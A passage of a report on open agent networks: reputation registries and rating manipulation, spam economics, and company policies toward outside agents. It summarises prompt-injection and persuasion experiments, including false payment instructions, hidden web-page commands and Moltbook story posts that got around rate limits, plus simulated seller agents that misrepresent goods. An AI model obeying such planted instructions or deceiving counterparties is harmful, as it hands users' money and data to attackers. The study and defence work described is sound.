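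The validation registry is for high-stakes work. An independent checker might repeat the agent's job and risk losing money if it gets it wrong. The drafts suggest that ratings are enough for ordering a pizza but a medical diagnosis needs stronger proof. By May 2026 nobody had put this registry into service on the three blockchains, so clients had only the ratings.

The designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserved trust, and did not expect anyone to trust a plain average of all ratings. The software rejects ratings from an agent's own owner or operators. Anyone who requests an average must list the reviewers to include, and can restrict the average to one label.

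A pre-launch draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to a range of 0 to 100 and required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The launched version has neither rule. According to the draft, the permission rule would only partly prevent spam, since a fraudster can sign permissions for its own fake clients. An agent could also have refused permission to a client that seemed likely to complain.

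### What the registries contained by May 2026

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
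| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, about 12,000 had a valid file that declared a service, though a declared service may not work. More than half of the Ethereum registrations gave no address for a file. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Some bulk registration was probably innocent. For example, a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses.

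Many ratings cannot have come from customers who found a service through the registry. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no file, and so no listed service. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain included no proof of payment or reference to a task.

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new blockchain address usually needs a little money to pay transaction fees, and the ledger records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address back to its first source of money and flagged reviewers that shared a source.

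This method can flag honest people, because strangers could share a funding source if they withdrew their first coins from the same exchange or used a platform that pays its customers' first fees. It can also miss coordinated reviewers, because it ignores addresses first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. On Base, one operator used such a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction.

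The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded from a common source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73 per cent of those ratings were exactly 70. This group supplied about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, so most of the ratings would still have come from one coordinated source even if the method had wrongly flagged many other reviewers.

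Without the flagged reviews, only about 6,000 agents on the three blockchains keep any rating, or 17.5 per cent of those that had one. Among agents that lose some ratings but keep others, the typical score falls by 11 points on Ethereum, rises by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changes on Base. The flagged reviews had therefore been inflating the typical score on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there concentrated on agents that offered a service, which looks like deliberate promotion. On Base they rated agents of every kind, including empty registrations, so their motive is less clear.

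### Moving an average with one rating

ERC-8004's built-in summary is an ordinary average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. Suppose an agent has ten ratings that average 90 and a rival wants to reduce the average to 50. The rival submits 11 × 50 − 10 × 90 = −350. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that to zero. The software accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, so no agent could collect enough honest ratings to be safe.

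The values range widely because reviewers can record things other than ratings. On Base, 732 entries labelled "revenues" averaged about 1,640, apparently in dollars. Averaging each label separately does not fully solve this, because reviewers on Ethereum used "review" for both ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop the one-rating attack but would not make manipulation expensive. Most agents have so few ratings that one more rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90. Even the average of the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 ratings of zero. A false rating on Base typically costs $0.0027 in fees, so 171 would cost about 46 cents. One address could submit them all, because the software lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly.

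Using the median instead of the average would help more, because an attacker would need roughly as many false ratings as there are honest ones. For the most-rated agent, that would still cost only about $4.

### The payments at stake

The typical fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues compared Base's fee with what agents earned there, using payments through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request. The server replies with a price, and the program resends the request with a signed payment, usually in a digital currency worth one dollar per unit.

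Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, about 259 times the cost of a false rating, and the mean was $16.74. These totals are probably too low because they leave out payments to shared accounts, but a false rating would divert only part of an agent's income. The study did not test whether anyone chose an agent because of a false score or lost money as a result. It shows that manipulation is cheap and coordinated reviewing is common, which is enough to make the raw scores unsafe to use.

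### What the proposed repairs would cost an attacker

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label, a median or similar summary, and a cap on each reviewer's influence. They also want the registry to hide inactive agents. These changes would remove obvious faults, but an attacker could get around the cap by using more addresses.

Their more important proposal is to require proof that a reviewer paid the agent. Such proof is currently optional and has little value because nobody checks it. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the ratings that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. A checked proof would force a saboteur to buy something from the agent it wanted to harm. It would do much less to prevent self-promotion, because an attacker who pays its own agent gets the money back and loses only the fees. It would also exclude reviews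 of free agents, and of agents paid by card or invoice.

The study also suggests that reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputed their rating. Attackers would then risk money, but so would honest critics, and someone would have to judge the disputes. Another proposal would limit the combined influence of reviewers funded from the same source. An attacker could respond by funding each address separately, and unrelated customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote. Nobody has yet tested these proposals together.

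### Anduin's ratings from payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer ratings from x402 payments instead of reviews. They did the work at the research arm of Circle, which issues digital dollars and so has an interest in this kind of commerce.

Anduin gives each buyer its own ratings. Suppose Alice's agent has paid $4 to a weather service and now needs a map service. Anduin looks at which map services the weather service's other buyers have paid. One of them has paid $8 to the weather service and $8 to a particular map service, and another has paid $1 to each. In its simplest form, Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. The map service's rating is the most that could flow to it from Alice's agent through the weather service and the other two buyers. Here the rating is 4, because Alice's $4 payment is the narrowest point.

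This version produced ties for 78 per cent of buyers. The best-performing version widens Alice's pipe according to how many buyers connect the two services. Two buyers connect them here, so her pipe has a width of 8 and the rating becomes 8.

An attacker can create a thousand fake buyers, have them pay its own map service, and get the money back. But the fake buyers affect Alice's ratings only if they also pay the weather service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at services Alice already uses can't raise its rating above m, however many identities it creates.

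The proof assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the attacker owns none of the services Alice has paid. An attacker could first sell something cheap and useful to many agents, then have its fake buyers pay that service, which would return the money to the attacker.

To test Anduin, the researchers took 90 days of payments and checked how it ranked the next new service each buyer paid. They also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to rank high in the lists of all 813 buyers in the test, who had spent $41,331 in total.

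| Ranking method | Buyers whose next service ranked first | Cost to rank first for all | Cost to reach the top ten for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of buyers with a service in common | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin predicts purchases about as well as the method in the second row and costs 23 times as much to defeat. The $8,259 is 20 per cent of what the buyers had spent, but an attacker might settle for a smaller effect. Reaching every buyer's top ten would cost about 3 per cent of their spending, and ranking first for the single largest buyer would cost $291. Even these amounts are much higher than the fraction of a cent that a false review costs.

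Payments are better evidence of demand than of quality. About half of the buyer-service pairs had only one payment, and even a bad service collects the first payment. The test therefore shows that Anduin can predict which service a buyer will try next, but that service may not be good for the buyer.

It also covers few buyers. Of the 136,646 that paid for something in the 90 days, only 3,656 bought anything in the following month, and the test covered the 813 that tried an established service for the first time. A buyer with no history gets no ratings, and a new service has none until a connected buyer buys from it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from an approved list, which would give whoever wrote the list control over their first choices.

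### Scores from a central service

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which combines how often other agents use an agent with how well it performs. Callers send regular reports to a central index with the number of calls they made, the share that succeeded, and the quality, speed, cost and risk of the work. The index calculates a usage score x and a competence score y for each agent, and combines them as

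xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ

where p sets the weight given to usage. At p = 0.5, an agent with four times the average usage and a quarter of the average competence would score the same as an average agent.

In a simulation of 100 agents, a small group of mediocre ones called each other constantly to appear popular. They received 11 to 12 per cent of the total score under AgentRank-UC and 14 to 17 per cent under a ranking by usage alone. A ranking by competence alone gave them 8 or 9 per cent, so including usage made the system easier to manipulate in this test.

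The simulated attackers inflated their calls but did not lie about the results, as a false reviewer on ERC-8004 can. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose that the index audit between 1 and 5 per cent of relationships and give more weight to verified agents, but they do not test these defences in their experiments or estimate the dollar cost of an attack. Colluding agents would have to pay for the computing behind their calls, and for any verification the index required. New agents would always have some visibility, but their reports would count for less at first. The company that ran the index would see how often every agent used every other, much as a large mail provider sees who writes to its users.

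*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that collects agents' experiences instead of call statistics. An agent looks up a tool or another agent before using it, and afterwards submits a score between 0 and 1 with reasons. Anyone can read the scores, but an agent needs a key from Cairn to submit one. A single rating has little effect. If an unrated agent's first rating is zero, its score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458.

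In simulations, Cairn's scores stayed accurate while most raters were honest, but their accuracy collapsed once dishonest raters approached half. Flagged reviewers wrote more than 90 per cent of ERC-8004's ratings on two of the three blockchains, so Cairn's scoring method would probably fail on those ratings. Cairn's security therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get many keys, which Chard and colleagues do not measure.

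Cairn's settings also work against agents with few customers. A rating loses half its weight every three days, and Cairn recommends an agent only if enough recent evidence remains. Under the default settings, an agent that received one full-weight rating a week would never qualify, even if every rating was perfect.

### Whether open reputation needs a large private observer

When a Gmail user reports spam, Google knows that the account exists and that it received the message. Google can also keep its scoring rules secret. ERC-8004 establishes only that some address submitted a number. Anduin comes closer to Gmail's level of evidence without a private observer, because a payment to an independent service is public and costly to fake. Its results suggest that open reputation can rank sellers with moderate security for buyers that already have a history, provided the attacker doesn't own the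 services those buyers use.

An open ledger also lets competitors study the same evidence. Xiong and colleagues found groups of coordinated reviewers without needing any company's permission. A service called Helixa already calculates its own scores for agents on Base instead of using ERC-8004's raw average. If most clients came to rely on one such service, it could become a gatekeeper. But a rival could start with the same records, whereas a new mail provider has no access to the spam complaints Gmail receives from its users.

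A public ledger reduces privacy. According to *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026), ERC-8004 creates a permanent public record of which agents deal with which clients. A company may not want competitors to see its suppliers. ACTA would let agents prove facts about themselves anonymously, but Anduin and the Sybil detection both rely on visible links between addresses. If companies hide those links, the platforms that process their transactions may again be the only ones able to judge agents' conduct.

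None of these systems has yet been shown to help against agent spam. They mostly rate agents that offer services, but A2A spam would come from clients, which don't have to register with ERC-8004. A client with bad ratings could also return under a new address. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent to a responsible user, but someone would still have to ensure that each user had only one identity, as Douceur's result implies. A receiver could instead accept requests only from clients with a long record of payments to independent services. That would make spam more expensive, but it would also turn away every honest company sending its first request.

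## Experiments on attacks that pass between agents

A mail filter has to decide whether a message is wanted. If it lets spam through, the message sits in an inbox until a person reads it. An agent has to read a stranger's message, act on part of it and refuse the rest. For example, a properly logged-in client might ask a hotel's agent for a double room on Friday and, in the same message, for the names of the other guests. The agent can't ignore all instructions from strangers, because then it couldn't take bookings.

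Experiments can measure how often agents get this wrong. That rate is part of p, the chance of success in the spammer's break-even formula.

### Six attacks on a demonstration system

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a test system from the A2A project's own sample code. A user gives a job to a host agent, which passes work over A2A to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers made versions of the system for travel, healthcare and finance. They tried six attacks, and ran four of them both with and without a guardrail, a program that screens messages for signs of abuse.

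| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Agent Cards | The system failed to pick out the genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Undeclared abilities | The system did not notice that an agent could do more than its card declared | 100% | Not tested |
| Unfinished tasks | Tasks waiting for input tied up the server | 100% | 85–91% |
| Circular tasks | Agents passed work around until time ran out | 100% | 66–73% |
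| Requests for internal files | A remote agent fetched a planted secret and returned it | 100% | 23–48% |
| Code hidden in results | A result containing the code reached the client | 100% | 91–94% |

In the Agent Card test, a model had to find one genuine card among ten close imitations. Random guessing would fail 91 per cent of the time, and the five models failed only slightly less often on average. Grok 4 did best of the five. A client that already held the real company's key could have checked a signature instead of comparing descriptions.

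The five rates of 100 per cent suggest that the sample system had no effective check at those points. This is a warning to anyone who copies the sample code, but a company's own system may include the request limits that A2A recommends. The last row measures only how often the code was delivered, and the user's browser would still have to run it for it to do damage.

The guardrail was NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. It worked best against requests for internal files, which contain recognisable private addresses. It did little against unfinished tasks, probably because each request looks harmless by itself. Li and colleagues recommend limiting how many unfinished tasks each client can have, but did not test this. They placed the guardrail between the user and the system, where it could not inspect the messages agents sent one another.

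The same six kinds of attack also worked on a system built with the Agent Network Protocol, a rival to A2A, where they succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

### Requests that a trusted agent passes on

In the test with internal files, the remote agent followed the request because it trusted the host that sent it. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, describes a longer chain of this kind, which he calls protocol pivoting, in a discussion draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026).

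Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent obeys and uses an MCP tool to reach an internal company system. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the first and accepts its request without question. The second agent negotiates with an outside firm in the first agent's name. The firm can verify that name, but doing so doesn't reveal that the instruction came from a web page.

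The draft describes this pattern but doesn't measure how often it works. The evidence is better for the step in which an MCP tool reaches an internal system. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city all fixed MCP servers that sent requests to web addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore choose which systems the server contacted.

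Google's public advisory rates its flaw as high severity, with a score of 8.0, and credits Mohiuddin. Much of the rest depends on his account. He says JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one that checked a list of approved domains and one that fetched any address it received. He also says that five US federal servers, including one that handles veterans' claims, had unresolved problems in October.

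Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would make this mistake independently. The five repairs support his prediction, though they can't show what share of MCP servers have the fault. His draft recommends checking the destination at the moment of connection, because an address can pass an earlier check and then lead somewhere else. This check works even if the agent's model has already followed the hidden instruction.

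### A false payment instruction

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, Ariel University, 2026) examines three systems that let agents find services and pay for them: CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents and the sample code for AP2, Google's payment protocol. It separates software faults, which attackers can exploit whatever model an agent uses, from attacks that have to persuade the model.

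The study lists 33 software faults, one of which combines three others. In one case, CoralOS requests payment details from a remote server and accepts whatever account the server returns. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS faults on running software. For AP2, 13 of the 14 findings come only from reading the sample code, so some may not exist in the systems companies use.

In a separate test of persuasion, Louck had eight models read a marketplace listing for a payment service. The listing falsely claimed that payments had to go to a particular account. Each model saw three versions of the claim at three settings for the randomness of its answers, with 20 trials per combination. An attack counted as successful only if the model chose the attacker's account.

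| Model | Success rate in 180 trials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98–100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 61–74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 6–15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0–2% |

Newer models were not always safer. The attacks never succeeded against Claude 3 Haiku, a cheap model and the oldest Claude in the test, but they nearly always succeeded against a much newer version of Mistral Large. Louck credits alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers intend. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, so the test could not isolate the cause.

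Louck also built a defence called PCAT, which sits between an agent and the services it pays. It checks that a marketplace has signed its replies, that a payment account belongs to a verified party and that nobody can spend the same authorisation twice. Two server processes spent the same authorisation twice in 30 to 57 per cent of trials without PCAT, depending on the delay between checking a payment and recording it, and in none with it. In a separate test, PCAT let through all 10,000 harmless requests.

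Fourteen of the 33 faults are in parts of the software that PCAT does not cover. PCAT also cannot stop a model from accepting a false claim in a properly signed listing. A list of approved payment accounts would stop the theft even if the model accepted the claim, but it would also stop an honest new seller from receiving money until somebody added the seller's account to the list.

### Sellers and buyers in simulated markets

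An earlier Microsoft study, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion in a simulated market where customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses' agents. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. The researchers compared the payments these businesses received with payments under honest descriptions.

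Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attack. When the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or on either of two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the strongest instructions redirected an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments to a dishonest restaurant. The same model accepted Louck's false payment claim in every trial. A success rate therefore applies to a particular model, task and wording, and an attacker can keep looking for a task and wording that work.

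Businesses could also win sales without deceiving anyone, because customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and seldom chose the third. If real shopping agents do the same, sellers will have a reason to send offers as fast as they can, even if the offers are poor.

*BazaarBench*, an academic project by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), studies the behaviour of the senders. The researchers ran markets in which 100 agents traded second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, put 20 of the agents under the control of the model they wanted to test, and ran it for another week. In some copies, these agents had ordinary instructions, and in others they were told to exploit other traders.

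When the tested sellers had ordinary instructions, 15.4 per cent of their deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had said. The share rose to 33.4 per cent when they were told to exploit. It rose from 13.9 to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1 to 16.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. A spammer may therefore get dishonest messages from one model far more often than from a closely related one.

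Cheating raised average earnings from $20 to $33 a week per agent. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, assuming that any buyer who inspected an item would notice any problem and refuse to buy. The averages became $17.65 without cheating and $18.18 with it, so the gain from cheating fell from $13 to 53 cents. Real inspections would miss some problems, and a buyer can't inspect advice or data as easily as a used tablet. But the result suggests that checking goods before payment can remove most of the profit from cheating without anyone identifying the cheats in advance.

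All five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers even when their instructions didn't call for dishonesty. Sales targets with deadlines raised the number of attempts from 71 to 107. The iLands agents were under similar pressure because they had to earn money before their balances ran out.

Seller agents that run on newer models also change the descriptions of their tools often. *Toolflation* (2026) reports on 20 test markets run in September 2026, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its descriptions in 77 per cent of its turns, Claude Opus 5 in 98 per cent and Grok 4.6 in every turn. A new description may simply be clearer, but if sellers rewrite their descriptions this often, a safety check on one version will soon be out of date.

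### Stories and harmless links on Moltbook

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the security company Zenity tested persuasion in its laboratory and then on strangers' agents on Moltbook. The researchers were Stav Cohen and Joao Donato, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*.

In the laboratory, Zenity copied Moltbook's feed of new posts, replaced one post with its own and showed the feed to test agents. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models, mostly ignored crude prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Stories, such as one about a supposed audit of the agent network, worked better, as did posts that ended with an open question or discussed agents' own settings. Zenity gives no success rates for this stage, but the finding matters for filtering because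 a search for typical attack phrases, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on Moltbook, would probably miss the posts that worked best.

The researchers then published similar posts on the real site with a link to a harmless page. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 network addresses in more than 70 countries. Some other agents republished versions of the posts.

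The number of network addresses may differ from the number of agents, because one agent may use several addresses and a curious person could have followed the link. Zenity Labs writes of "over 1,000" agents in one place and "hundreds" in another. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link, so the visits don't give a success rate. Opening a link is also a much smaller step than making a payment.

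The field stage reveals more about Moltbook's defences, which slowed the campaign but did not stop it. The site let a new account post only once every two hours, so the researchers created more accounts. It suspended accounts that repeated a post, so they used software to write a different version each time. They also upvoted their own posts, supplying 14 of the 35 upvotes on one of them.

Other people's cryptocurrency spam was also an obstacle because it pushed new posts out of view within five to ten minutes. An agent that checked the feed every 30 minutes therefore had at best a one-in-three chance of seeing any particular post.

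### The fee that would stop a persuasive message

Louck's results can replace the guessed response rates in the break-even formula. GPT-4o sent the payment to the attacker in 68 per cent of trials. If a successful theft is worth $500, the attacker breaks even when each message costs

0.68 × $500 = $340

No honest company would pay that to contact a stranger. The figure is too high for real traffic, though, because every agent in the trials read the listing and was ready to pay. If only one message in a thousand reached a GPT-4o agent that read the listing and was ready to pay, and the others earned nothing, p would fall to 0.068 per cent and the break-even fee to 34 cents. The one-cent deposit that would have wiped out the profits of email spam would still be far too small to make these attacks unprofitable.

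Limiting what an attacker gains from each success may be easier than raising the fee. If an agent needed its principal's approval for any payment above $5, the break-even fee in the same example would fall to about a third of a cent. A one-cent deposit would be enough to make the attack unprofitable, provided recipients always kept it and the attacker could not get around the limit with many small payments.

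For the models that resisted all 180 trials, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2 per cent. If each theft brought in $500, an attacker could pay up to $10 per message at that rate without losing money. To show that a one-cent fee was enough to make attacks unprofitable, testers would need to establish a rate below one in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 trials without a success. At the price Louck paid to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, those trials would cost about $260. The testers would have to keep changing the attack, because repeating one failed message 150,000 times would reveal little about whether a different message would succeed.

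Louck's 1,440 trials cost 72 cents in total, so attackers can afford to run the same tests. A model can therefore look safer against a fixed set of attacks than it would be against someone who keeps adjusting them. Operators of real systems can also adjust, by removing a listing or cancelling a credential after the first theft, but none of the laboratory tests measured how quickly they would.

Because many agents share a model, many may also fail at once. If 10,000 agents that could make payments all used a model that always complied with a certain malicious message, an attacker could rob most of them before anyone noticed. The attacker would get nothing if the model resisted that message. The losses from agent spam therefore depend on which models run the agents that companies allow to spend money, and on how many of those agents accept messages from strangers.

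## Who admits agents today, and the effects on safety and concentration

The owners of large websites and messaging services decide which outside agents can reach their users, and several have already blocked some. Mail providers restricted unknown senders only after spam had become a serious problem. If companies restrict agents mainly to protect their advertising or their own assistants, agent networks could close before spam arrives, and email would be the wrong model for predicting how they develop.

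A company worried about abuse should be willing to admit any agent that passes a reasonable security check, and to put its own agent through the same check. One protecting its business would probably exclude rivals' agents even when they are safe. Most companies have both motives, so the conditions they set are better evidence of why they exclude an agent than the reasons they give.

### Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta

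Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. When a user asks the agent to buy something, it clicks through Amazon's site while logged in to the user's account. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post whose author used to work at the browser maker Mozilla, quotes Amazon's complaint. Amazon objects that Comet identifies itself as Google's Chrome browser, that criminals could hijack the agent to steal customers' data, and that Comet spoils Amazon's personalised shopping experience.

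The security complaint has merit. The browser company Brave showed that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could make Comet hand over the user's Perplexity account and email. An attacker could also hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon, and Comet would struggle to block them because it has to read product pages. Educated Guesswork doubts that this was enough to make Amazon sue, since ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage and criminals have easier ways to defraud shoppers. That is reasonable for an attack on one shopper, but it may understate the danger of one message that works on every agent running the same model.

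Amazon could also lose money from an agent that works perfectly. Sellers pay to appear near the top of its search results, and an agent can skip those adverts and rank products by what its user wants. Suppose a retailer earns $1 in advertising on each order a person places and loses $50 whenever an agent's order goes wrong. It then loses more from missed advertising than from bad orders if fewer than 2 per cent of agents' orders go wrong ($1 ÷ $50). Only Amazon has the data to make this comparison for its own store.

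Agents that are asked to identify themselves may have reason to give a false name. Browsers have long copied one another's names because websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise. The label Chrome sends to websites, for example, mentions Mozilla and Safari. An agent that gives its real name is also easier to block.

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. Twelve days later, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked it, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from the assistant, which goes far beyond asking the agent to identify itself. Meta refused, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026), and shoppers who try to use Muse on Amazon now get an automatic message about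 an unauthorised agent. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

Amazon had only twelve days to see abuse through Muse, although it may have been acting on its experience with Comet. Commercial interest better explains such a broad policy. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and its Buy for Me feature orders goods from other companies' websites. It does not oppose open standards in general. In April 2026 it joined the council that steers the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for dealings between agents and businesses, according to the newsletter *The Agentic Commerce Frontier* (2026). Google and Shopify developed the protocol, which can run over A2A or MCP, according to AAIF, the foundation that houses both. Amazon therefore has a say in rules that it may one day apply to agents in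 its own shop.

The Perplexity case has reached a federal appeals court, where much of the argument concerned who is accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's lawyer said it can't be the user alone, because the shopping stops without a connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's own machine, and doubts that Amazon would be any happier. If Amazon wins on this point, a website's terms could legally restrict which software its customers use. The same reasoning might apply to ad blockers.

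### Restrictions at eBay, WhatsApp and Instinct

eBay's user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents" since February 2026, along with any automated process that places orders without a person reviewing them. There is a practical case for this, since a mistaken bid can cause trouble for a private seller. But eBay can make exceptions, and the ban sets no security standard that would entitle an agent to one. eBay could use its discretion to admit safe agents or to admit business partners, so the wording fits either motive.

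Meta refused to withdraw Muse from Amazon, but it has kept rival assistants off WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed its terms to bar companies whose main product is an AI assistant from offering it through WhatsApp's interface for businesses. A shop could still use AI to answer its own customers. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, and in February 2026 it took the preliminary view that Meta had broken competition rules.

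Meta said that chatbots had strained systems designed for other uses. Heavy traffic would justify a fee or a cap on messages, which Meta could have applied to every assistant. It is a weaker explanation for banning a whole class of competitors, especially as Meta's own assistant stayed. PPC Land reports that Meta has since added a shopping agent to WhatsApp in the United States. The ban is the clearest case of a company shutting out rivals to its own product.

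Instinct, a startup whose personal agent competes with Muse, keeps messages between agents inside its own product. It issues every identity, so it can limit or remove any sender without consulting anyone. There is no sign that spam made Instinct close the network. A young company may start with a closed system because it is easier to build, and may later open it or decide to keep its users inside it.

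Banks have a stronger security case than shops for blocking agents, because an attacker who controls a bank customer's agent might empty the account. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that JPMorgan is blocking agents. Mercury, another financial company, lets its customers' agents check balances, sort spending and request transfers, but sends a transfer only after it passes the account's approval rules. The two companies face similar threats, so the danger alone does not force either to keep agents out.

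### Cloudflare's place between agents and websites

Cloudflare filters traffic for a large number of websites, so its tools can affect an agent's access to many of them at once. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Cloudflare employees Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes the company as sitting "in the middle" of agents' dealings with websites. Cloudflare supplies the tools that check agents' signed requests and enforce each site owner's decision about which agents to admit.

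Abuse explains more in this case than it does at Amazon. Galilee and colleagues say that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since their last visit. The sites pay to serve those pages again, much as relay owners once paid to deliver a spammer's mail. Crawlers that copy whole sites add to the cost. This case is the closest to email's history, although the unwanted traffic is visits to web pages rather than messages to agents.

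Cloudflare also has commercial reasons to manage this traffic. It sells software that lets site owners charge agents, and it provides agents with a browser and a place to run. In August 2026 it added wallets that agents can pay from, along with an optional identity (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Galilee and colleagues call the company neutral and say that its own products get no privileged path. They also warn of a possible future in which a few companies own discovery, identity and payments and everyone else has to go through them.

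Cloudflare's neutrality depends partly on its default settings. Site owners can choose which bots to admit, but many will never change the defaults, and in July 2025 the company began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the sites that block an agent chose to do so and how many kept the default setting. Cloudflare could publish those numbers without naming customers.

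### An open standard that lets companies refuse

Some of the same companies are building a more orderly way to admit agents. On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and Instinct among the two companies' partners.

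A company that adopts Poppy publishes a file at a fixed address on its domain, much like an Agent Card. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* gives the example of a hotel. Any agent may search for rooms, but it can see a guest's reservations only after the guest signs in on the hotel's page, and it can book a room only with the guest's approval. The guest or the hotel can revoke the agent's access at any time. Usually, a company must either block an agent or let it do everything its user can do.

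These steps address the abuse described in earlier sections, because a stranger's agent can do little harm by searching, and an agent with more power acts for a known customer. But each company still decides which agents to allow, so Amazon could adopt Poppy in full and keep refusing Muse.

Announced adoption was quick. Sierra published a draft on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November. By then the project had more than 100 partners, every Shopify shop was publishing a Poppy file automatically, and Muse was looking for one on each site it visited, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026). On 17 November, however, the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury were still in version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't read. This is a small sample, checked within days of the release, but it shows why announcements overstate what agents can do. Signed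 approvals and the payments tied to them were still at the planning stage.

The backers also stand to gain. According to Stripe, its Link service lets Muse check out at more than a million businesses and provides a single-use card for use at others. Stripe and Shopify have also joined a rival protocol run by Visa, so they will earn something whichever standard wins. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined Poppy at its launch, as BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* noted, even though Sierra's head, Bret Taylor, also chairs OpenAI. By November, OpenAI's logo was among the partners.

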